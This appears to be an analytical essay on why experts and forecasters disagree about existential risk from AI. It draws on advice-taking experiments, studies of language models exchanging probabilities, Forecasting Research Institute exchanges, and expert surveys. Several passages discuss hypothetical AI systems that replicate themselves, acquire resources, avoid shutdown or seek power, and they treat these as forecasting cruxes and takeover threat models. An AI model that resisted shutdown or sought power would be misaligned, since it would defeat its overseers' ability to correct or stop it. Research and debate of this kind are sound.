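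Justified doubt can't explain the average result in Yaniv's first study, because the advisers were slightly more accurate than the students they advised. It may explain part of the pattern, since students with above-average accuracy had more reason to rely on themselves, and they gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. In the experiments reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people gave more weight to good advice than to poor advice, but too little to both. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If people judge forecasters of AI risk in the same way, one conspicuous failed prediction may harm a forecaster's reputation more than one success improves it.

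Yaniv prefers the explanation that people lack access to the adviser's reasons. In his third study, the computer made up advice by raising or lowering each student's answer by a fixed number of years. The students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, even though they could not know which advice did. Presumably they remembered something that supported it. Yaniv also argues that people who know more can recall more evidence for their own answers, which would explain why they discount advice more. But people would behave the same way if they simply had a fair idea of how much they know.

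In Soll and Mannes (2011), *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants averaged estimates when all of them came from other people, but often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own. They had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both cases, so doubt about the adviser's competence is not enough to explain the difference. Soll and Mannes also tested whether people favored their own estimates because they had access to their own reasons or because they overrated their own ability, and found that neither adequately explained the extra weight. The bias blind spot makes overconfidence plausible, but this experiment is evidence against it being the whole explanation.

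People may make poor use of others' opinions partly because they already have their own. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, participants estimated the calories in various foods from other people's answers. Those who could not form their own estimate beforehand used the answers less egocentrically and were more accurate. An organizer can keep participants from forming an estimate first when the question is new, but not when they have been publishing their views on AI for ten years.

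People may also discount advice in the laboratory out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that too much trust in ordinary life can have very bad consequences. A commentary on Yaniv's research in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* suggests that people favor their own beliefs because others may try to mislead them, and that argument evolved partly to overcome this caution. The students' anonymous advisers had no reason to mislead anyone, but many speakers in the AI dispute have careers or investments at stake, so some extra caution is easier to defend there.

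### Language models that exchange probabilities

Language models give experimenters even more control, because they can hide information from a model completely and run the same conversation many times. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two models different halves of the map of a small maze. The models took turns sending each other either a proposed next move or a probability for each possible move.

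Shi and colleagues first show in theory why sharing probabilities can be more informative than sharing yes-or-no answers. In a version of their example, Alice sees the first and third of three coins, and Bob sees the second. The probability of an event starts at 50%. At each coin, it goes up if the number of tails so far, including that coin, is even and down if it is odd. The changes are 20, 15 and 10 points, in that order. The coins land heads, tails, heads. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, she says 70%, he says 55%, and she then says 45%, which is correct. If they say only whether the event is more likely than not, they say yes all three times. Bob's probability would be above 50% whichever way his coin landed, so Alice never learns what he saw. Across all possible tosses, exchanging only yes-or-no answers leads them to the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Two people who only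 tell each other whether they are worried about AI may have the same problem.

Small models that Shi and colleagues trained on mazes behaved as the theory predicts. They solved more mazes in each of four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the experimenters distorted the probabilities by making them too extreme, or by also pulling them towards the previous speaker's numbers, performance fell from round to round.

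The general-purpose models did much worse. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, exchanging stated probabilities was no better than exchanging moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it was only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to learn a correction that made the stated probabilities better calibrated. The correction at least doubled every model's average success after four rounds. Some of this gain had little to do with interpreting another agent's uncertainty, because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left did about as well as the correction, though for GPT-5 the correction did slightly better.

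The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes when they were passed the whole response, including the reasoning, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the full map. The models evidently could not use what they heard, whereas ideal reasoners never do worse for hearing more. Longer explanations may not always help people either, though people may be better at asking for the part they need. The experiment measured only solved mazes, so it shows when communication improves decisions but not whether the models came to agree on probabilities.

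In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured opinions directly in eight smaller models from four families. He showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have given a probability for a claim, then told it a peer's probability and recorded its new one. The claims included 15 truths, 15 popular falsehoods and 15 open questions. Across 73,080 trials, he calculated a weight with the formula Yaniv used for students. When the peer's probability was at least 30 points from the model's initial one, 5% to 24% of each model's revisions moved away from the peer's number.

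Dhayalkar then let groups of 12 agents talk for eight rounds, and used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. In simulations without agents who refused to change their minds, at least 90% of groups reached a consensus for each of the six models whose rates he gives. But with four of the eight models, the simulated groups mostly came to believe false claims. The two smallest models raised their probabilities about as much for false claims as for true ones, and their groups ended in the same place whether their average starting probability was 30% or 70%. These agents shared a tendency to say yes, and each exchange added to it, so they were neither pooling evidence nor conforming to the initial majority. They had no private evidence to pool, because Dhayalkar had assigned their starting probabilities. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to opinions, not Aumann's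 conditions. His largest model has nine billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

Talking can also make groups of models more accurate. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), the majority opinion in groups of agents tended to move towards the correct answer on questions that had one, especially for Gemma, GPT and Qwen models. The paper suggests that such groups benefit in the same way as a model given more time to compute. If so, the agents are correcting errors rather than pooling information, and error correction would still be useful to people who make mistakes.

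Together, these results make convergence among models weak evidence of accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) adds that copies of one model tend to make the same errors. It gives a standard approximation in which *n* opinions whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are worth about two independent ones.

### From short tasks to forecasts for 2100

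On these short tasks, an experimenter can measure whether a revision improved a judgment, pay for accuracy the same day and, as Soll and Mannes did, tell people how accurate past judgments were. Someone who forecasts a catastrophe by 2100 gets no such feedback, so she can't learn from her results that she should have listened more to other people.

The stakes in these experiments are also low. Yaniv paid about 30 cents for each answer with a below-average error, and his students revised their answers privately on a computer, without having to justify them. A researcher who lowers her estimate of AI risk from 25% to 5% may have to explain the change to colleagues and reconsider her career. Higher stakes might make people listen more carefully or defend their own views harder, and these experiments don't show which.

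Most of the advice in these experiments was also a number from a stranger, given without reasons. Skeptics and worried experts can question each other's reasons for weeks, so the laboratory results don't directly predict how much weight they will give each other's opinions.

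## Structured exchanges between AI-risk skeptics and worried experts

In two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagree about AI risk weeks or months to question each other's reasons. Participants had time, moderators, and pay or other incentives, which people arguing about AI in public rarely have.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe, ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI among other threats to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

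Neither group changed the other's forecasts much, perhaps partly because the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and believes most forecasters say 5% has little reason to reconsider, even if most of them say 0.4%. But this doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either.

Some readers thought the tournament was a weak test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these criticisms.

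### Eight weeks in 2023

The second project, the 2023 exchange, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) all came from the tournament. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons for that estimate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organizers expected each to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

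Before the project, the organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material on the risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each summarized the other's view and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. Most of the other discussion took place on an online forum, and most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organizations including DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

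The skeptics and the worried experts all forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
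|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics did not clearly move towards the concerned participants, since their median forecast rose but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one whose forecast rose only because the initial figure was mistyped. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

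Little of this movement seems to have come from the other side's arguments. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of the three went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in research now looked more likely. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of it, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group of people who only followed the news for eight weeks, so we can't tell how much the medians would have moved without discussion.

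### How much evidence would close the gap

At the end of the eight-week project, the median concerned participant's odds of a catastrophe were 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the median skeptic's were 0.12 to 99.88, or about 0.0012, a ratio of about 208 to 1. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so moving a skeptic from 0.12% to 20% would take about 7.7 bits. The gap at the start was about 333 to 1, or 8.4 bits. It therefore narrowed by about 0.7 bits over the eight weeks, and the project may not have caused all of that change.

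A factor of 208 seems less hopeless when expressed as 7.7 bits. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, each flag from Ana's test multiplied the odds by four, which is two bits, so four independent flags would more than close the gap. If the two sides differed only because one had seen a few striking results, that side could have shown them to the other in an afternoon.

The organizers also chose people who disagreed strongly, which made the gap larger than it is among forecasters in general. In the tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction differed by a factor of only about eight in odds, or three bits. The comparison is rough because the questions and groups differed, but most of the 7.7 bits may come from whom the organizers invited.

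Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other, that they expected different developments by 2030, that they expected different developments in the longer run, and that they saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Both said the skeptics' case rests on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everybody, how little of the worry has been tested against experience, and how likely people are to control a danger they can see coming. They said the concerned case rests on rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and companies' incentives to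 be careless.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' list of the other side's best arguments omitted an important one. The concerned group had argued that humanity survives only if many things go right, and that some of these are unlikely. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi similarly said that skeptics tend to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and get a low number, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival and get a fairly low number for that. Both sides can multiply correctly, but someone who has not noticed that the other side assumes the opposite outcome by default may think its members are making arithmetic mistakes.

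Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and one skeptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied. Some complained that the others had misunderstood their arguments or had their facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right to me. The participants had plainly heard the main arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain the gap. But being able to list an argument shows only a basic understanding of it, and the researchers allow that deeper understanding may take longer.

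### Looking for a crux that both sides accept

If the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen by 2030, they should mostly agree about the risk once they know what happened. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of them and around an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated its probability and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of a catastrophe that each person's answers implied if it did not happen.

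Their first measure, the *value of information*, is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer to a crux. In one of their examples, a concerned participant at 25% gives a crux a 20% chance. She would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These two forecasts have to average out to her present one, and they do:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is one bit at 50% and zero at certainty. At her current forecast of 25%, it is 0.81 bits. It would fall to 0.34 bits if she moved to 6.2% and rise to 0.88 bits if she moved to 29.7%, for a weighted average of 0.77 bits. She therefore expects the crux to remove about 0.04 bits, or 5% of what she would learn from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. This is typical, as the single most informative crux was worth 5.3% of an oracle for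 the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

A crux can inform both people without bringing them together, so the researchers also measured its *value of discrimination*, which is how much they can expect it to reduce the disagreement between two people. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, if we count a ten-minute version of the same question. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael:

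| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers weighted the two outcomes by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, about 22%. This gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The researchers measured disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than in points. On that scale, the crux reduces the disagreement by 5.35%, which they translated into 1.2 points.

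The crux closes so little of the gap because Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by her own probabilities, must average to the one she holds today. She therefore expects no change on average, and the same is true of Blake. If both of them gave the finding the same chance, the expected gap would stay at almost exactly 22.7 points. It narrows only because Yael gives the finding a higher probability than the compromise figure. Even if we use Blake's 15% instead, the gap narrows by just 1.8 points.

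Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree about extinction only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their disagreement would be over once 2030 arrived. By contrast, Blake and Yael differ far more about what the test results would mean than about what the results will be. They would still be about 19 points apart after a reassuring result and 30 points apart after an alarming one.

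This crux still suggests what could persuade skeptics. If testers found the three abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a shift of about 3.3 bits and far more than eight weeks of argument achieved. But the median skeptic gave that finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected convergence. Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if testers didn't find the abilities.

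Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government required tests before companies release AI systems, or whether AI became a partisan issue. The two sides' forecasts did not overlap on whether world economic growth would exceed 15% a year by 2070, with medians of 2% and 43%. But ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI would soon be dangerous.

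We shouldn't put much weight on any single conditional forecast. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median forecast if such events happened was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their forecast if the events never happened. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention to AI. The researchers discarded 2% of the conditional forecasts as logically incoherent. After they allowed for chance, few of the cruxes were clearly better than others.

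### What each side expects in the longer run

The two sides come much closer together when the question covers more kinds of harm or a longer period:

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of several severe harms from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
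| Any of these harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The severe harms include extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The skeptics also expect AI to become very capable. They gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, compared with the concerned group's 88%.

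The two sides disagree about what happens after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. Skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. They gave a 20% chance that people will develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

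The groups also disagreed widely about whether an AI system would want to harm people. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. Skeptics accepted that a system could have such a goal, but saw no reason to expect that goal rather than countless others. Concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and remove people who might interfere.

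These answers suggest how smaller differences can produce large ones in the final number. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI far exceeds human abilities, how often it develops dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society responds. Suppose that a catastrophe needs all four to go badly, and that each group gives every step the same probability once the earlier steps have happened. The concerned group's 20% then works out to 67% per step, and the skeptics' 0.12% works out to 19% per step. Reasonable people differ that much on many questions. If the skeptics accepted 67% for one step, their estimate would rise only to about 0.4%. This is another reason no single crux could bring the groups close together.

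The agreement about the next thousand years should not reassure us too much, because two people can both say "about a third" for different reasons, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries. It does show that the skeptics did not think AI was harmless. One of them wrote that the same policies should follow whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### Theory, precedent and whom to believe

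Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that seem to go beyond AI. Concerned participants put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics doubted that such arguments are much help in predicting the future. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

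These conclusions are based on what participants wrote about AI, so they can't show that the difference extends to other subjects. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that if the concerned trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the concerned need a theory because they expect a break with the past and have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect no break can point to the historical record. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to study how the same people argue about other subjects.

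One commenter took the skeptics' resistance as evidence against the worried experts' case, writing that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. This point has some merit, but the skeptics also failed to persuade the specialists, and the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about politics that resolve within two years.

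The two sides would listen to different people, which is the clearest sign of a deeper division. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would raise the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the second question would not change their own forecasts if that happened. One explained that these researchers think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so it was unclear why their change of mind should matter. This question would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the two sides, since it would move only the concerned group.

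### Which of the conditions for agreement failed

Agreement theorems require six conditions, and the 2023 project came closer to meeting some of them than most disputes do.

The participants answered the same question, and the organizers specified what would count as human, saying that people who all chose to become digital would not count as extinct. The cruxes were defined less precisely. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine a system that defies governments, while a skeptic may imagine one that only technically fits the wording. They could then seem to disagree about what an event would mean when they are imagining different events.

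They also knew roughly what the others thought, since they spent weeks discussing each other's forecasts and reasons on the same platform. Some may have misjudged the other side's numbers, as people did in the tournament, but with a common prior this could hardly sustain a gap of 20 points. They had enough time to talk, since by Aaronson's bound, ideal reasoners with a common prior could have reached rough agreement within hours. Specialists may need longer to pass on what they have learned from years of working with AI models than to pass on an argument, and the project did not test for that.

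Limits on computation clearly mattered, because forecasts made after an hour's thought were very different from those made after ten minutes. But both sides had these limits, and random errors alone wouldn't make every skeptic's forecast lower than every concerned participant's. Errors could sustain the gap if they were systematic, or if each side believed the other's errors were worse.

That leaves the common prior and each side's trust in the other's reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups started with different priors, got little new evidence from each other, and did not trust each other's reasoning enough to update much.

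The question about the five researchers helps to separate differences in priors from distrust of how the researchers interpret evidence. Suppose Ana puts a risk at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%, and Ana then halves her estimate after seeing something new. Her odds have fallen from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 4/9. If Ben trusts her to update correctly and agrees with her about what such evidence means, he should multiply his own odds by the same factor, which lowers his estimate to about 0.45%, even though he doesn't share her prior. So if skeptics differed from the researchers only in their priors, they should lower their forecasts when the researchers lower theirs. Most skeptics said they wouldn't, which suggests that they distrust how the researchers interpret evidence.

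This is only suggestive. The skeptics spent just ten minutes on the question, and some may have thought that a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% wasn't worth recording. The concerned participants' distrust was also less complete. Their median member would be at 28% if the superforecasters became much more worried and at about 17% if they didn't. Different priors probably matter too, since it is hard to see how distrust alone would have produced such different opinions.

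These results also may not apply to other people. The project had 22 participants, and the skeptics among them had kept their forecasts below 1% through the whole tournament. The organizers had therefore selected skeptics who had already heard arguments for higher numbers and resisted them, which made people who change their minds easily less likely to take part. Nobody can score the forecasts before 2100, so we don't know which side should have changed its forecasts.

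### Exchanges in other fields and with other audiences

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often convert each other either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioral sciences. (Philip Tetlock also worked on the 2023 project.) About 34% reported that they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds.

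Unlike the people who argued about AI, these scholars could design an experiment together and look at the result. Even so, none of them said that the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their adversaries had not changed their views enough. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but added that the results had not justified doing so.

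The 34% figure may well be too high for adversarial collaborations in general. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people but heard only from scholars whose projects had led to a publication or were close to one, and they relied on these scholars' memories. The figure also doesn't measure how far anyone moved. If a change of any size counts, 15 of the 22 participants in the AI project changed their beliefs, since they revised their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error. Participants in the AI dispute therefore don't seem unusually unwilling to change their minds compared with scholars in other fields.

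People who know less about the subject change their estimates more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who has co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

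| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the idea that arguments work mainly by giving people information they lack, so someone who has heard a case many times should hardly change their mind on hearing it again. That would also explain why newcomers at Harvard changed their views more in an hour than the skeptics did in eight weeks, because the skeptics had known the arguments since the tournament.

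But the evidence is thin. These people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they began with estimates far above most surveys. The speaker co-wrote the study, and some of the audience may have felt expected to be more worried afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. The result for experts comes from two people. A change of opinion after one persuasive talk also doesn't show that the new opinion is more accurate. A talk by an equally able skeptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way, which Kestin and Soares did not test.

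Before the event, people's estimates did not depend noticeably on how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had already heard more gave lower estimates. So the event created a disagreement between newcomers and people who knew the arguments, even though they had all listened to the same discussion.

### What near-term forecasts can settle

The tournament also asked about nearer events, some of which researchers can already score. Superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Kestin and Soares cite work from 2025 in which AI systems proved capable of winning gold. Both groups therefore underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by about twice as many years as the experts.

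This is only one question, and someone who was wrong about AI in mathematics may not be wrong about extinction. By the 2023 participants' own account, the mathematics result shouldn't change their estimates of the risk much. They were asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median forecast was 20% among skeptics and 10% in the concerned group. If AI did so, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate would have been slightly lower if AI solved such problems than if it didn't.

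Even if one side's forecasts of AI progress prove much better, the other side can keep its view of the danger without contradicting itself. A skeptic who underestimated what AI can do may still say that capable systems won't develop dangerous goals, and that people will stop them if they do. Forecasts about those two claims would be a better test. They include forecasts of whether evaluators will find models that can replicate and avoid shutdown, and whether developers will have to disable an expensive system because it has started to seek power. Most of the 2023 questions have a 2030 deadline, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far accuracy on them should raise trust in a forecast for 2100.

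## Surveys: whether experts have the same information and answer the same question

People may disagree about AI risk because they know different things or because they are answering different questions. Neither explanation requires them to have different priors. Surveys can help test both, since researchers can ask people what they have read as well as what they believe, and can word the same question differently for different groups.

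### What experts know about AI safety

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had worked in the field for at least a year. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so about 10% replied. Around two thirds were academics. Most of the AI safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

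Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of opinions. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected future AI systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves and that the risk of catastrophe is generally overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The respondents didn't split into two separate camps. Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

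Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their final goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. Another was *scalable oversight*, methods for controlling systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

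The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated is only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The worry may also have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and the safety researchers had chosen to work on it. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and they disagreed far more strongly than everyone else that the risks are overstated. A few very worried, very well-read people could produce much of a correlation this weak. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

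If unfamiliarity caused the skepticism, reading the missing arguments should make people less skeptical. Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the article. This is a weak test, because only 87 people got that far and they read for less than five minutes. Still, the skeptics of 2023 also changed little after far more reading. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the disagreement between people who have followed the subject and people who haven't, as the changes among newcomers at Harvard suggest. It probably explains much less of the disagreement among people who know the arguments.

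Worried experts can lack information too. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than researchers at leading AI companies were. The company researchers may know more because they have used systems that nobody outside has seen, but they may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

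Different information can easily explain why people give different answers to a survey, since each person answers alone. But an academic who learns that a company researcher expects explosive growth can take that as a sign of what she has seen, just as Ben could infer Ana's test result from her probability. If they still disagree once their opinions are common knowledge, private information alone can't explain it. He may doubt her judgment, for example, or have started from a different prior.

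### How the wording changes the answer

The research group AI Impacts has run a series of large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions nearly identical to those in the earlier editions. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction:

| What respondents estimated the probability of | Median answer |
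|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome | 10% |

Any catastrophe that fits the third version also fits the first, so the first should receive an answer at least as high. But its median answer was half that of the third, perhaps because people find a catastrophe more believable when the question mentions how it might happen. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

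IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%, depending on the version of the question. On another question, about how good or bad very capable AI would be for humans, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction given as the example. These answers can be consistent, because someone might expect humanity to lose control permanently without thinking this would be extremely bad.

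The latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses, and the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose to 10%. About 10% of those invited replied. The sample probably includes too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

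The same edition shows a far larger effect of wording on forecasts of progress. When AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the dates should be close together. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people asked about full automation gave later dates in previous editions too. AI Impacts isn't sure why the difference is so large.

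Asking about extinction at all may affect the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its extinction question. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which an open question led only 3% to name existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about a more immediate problem.

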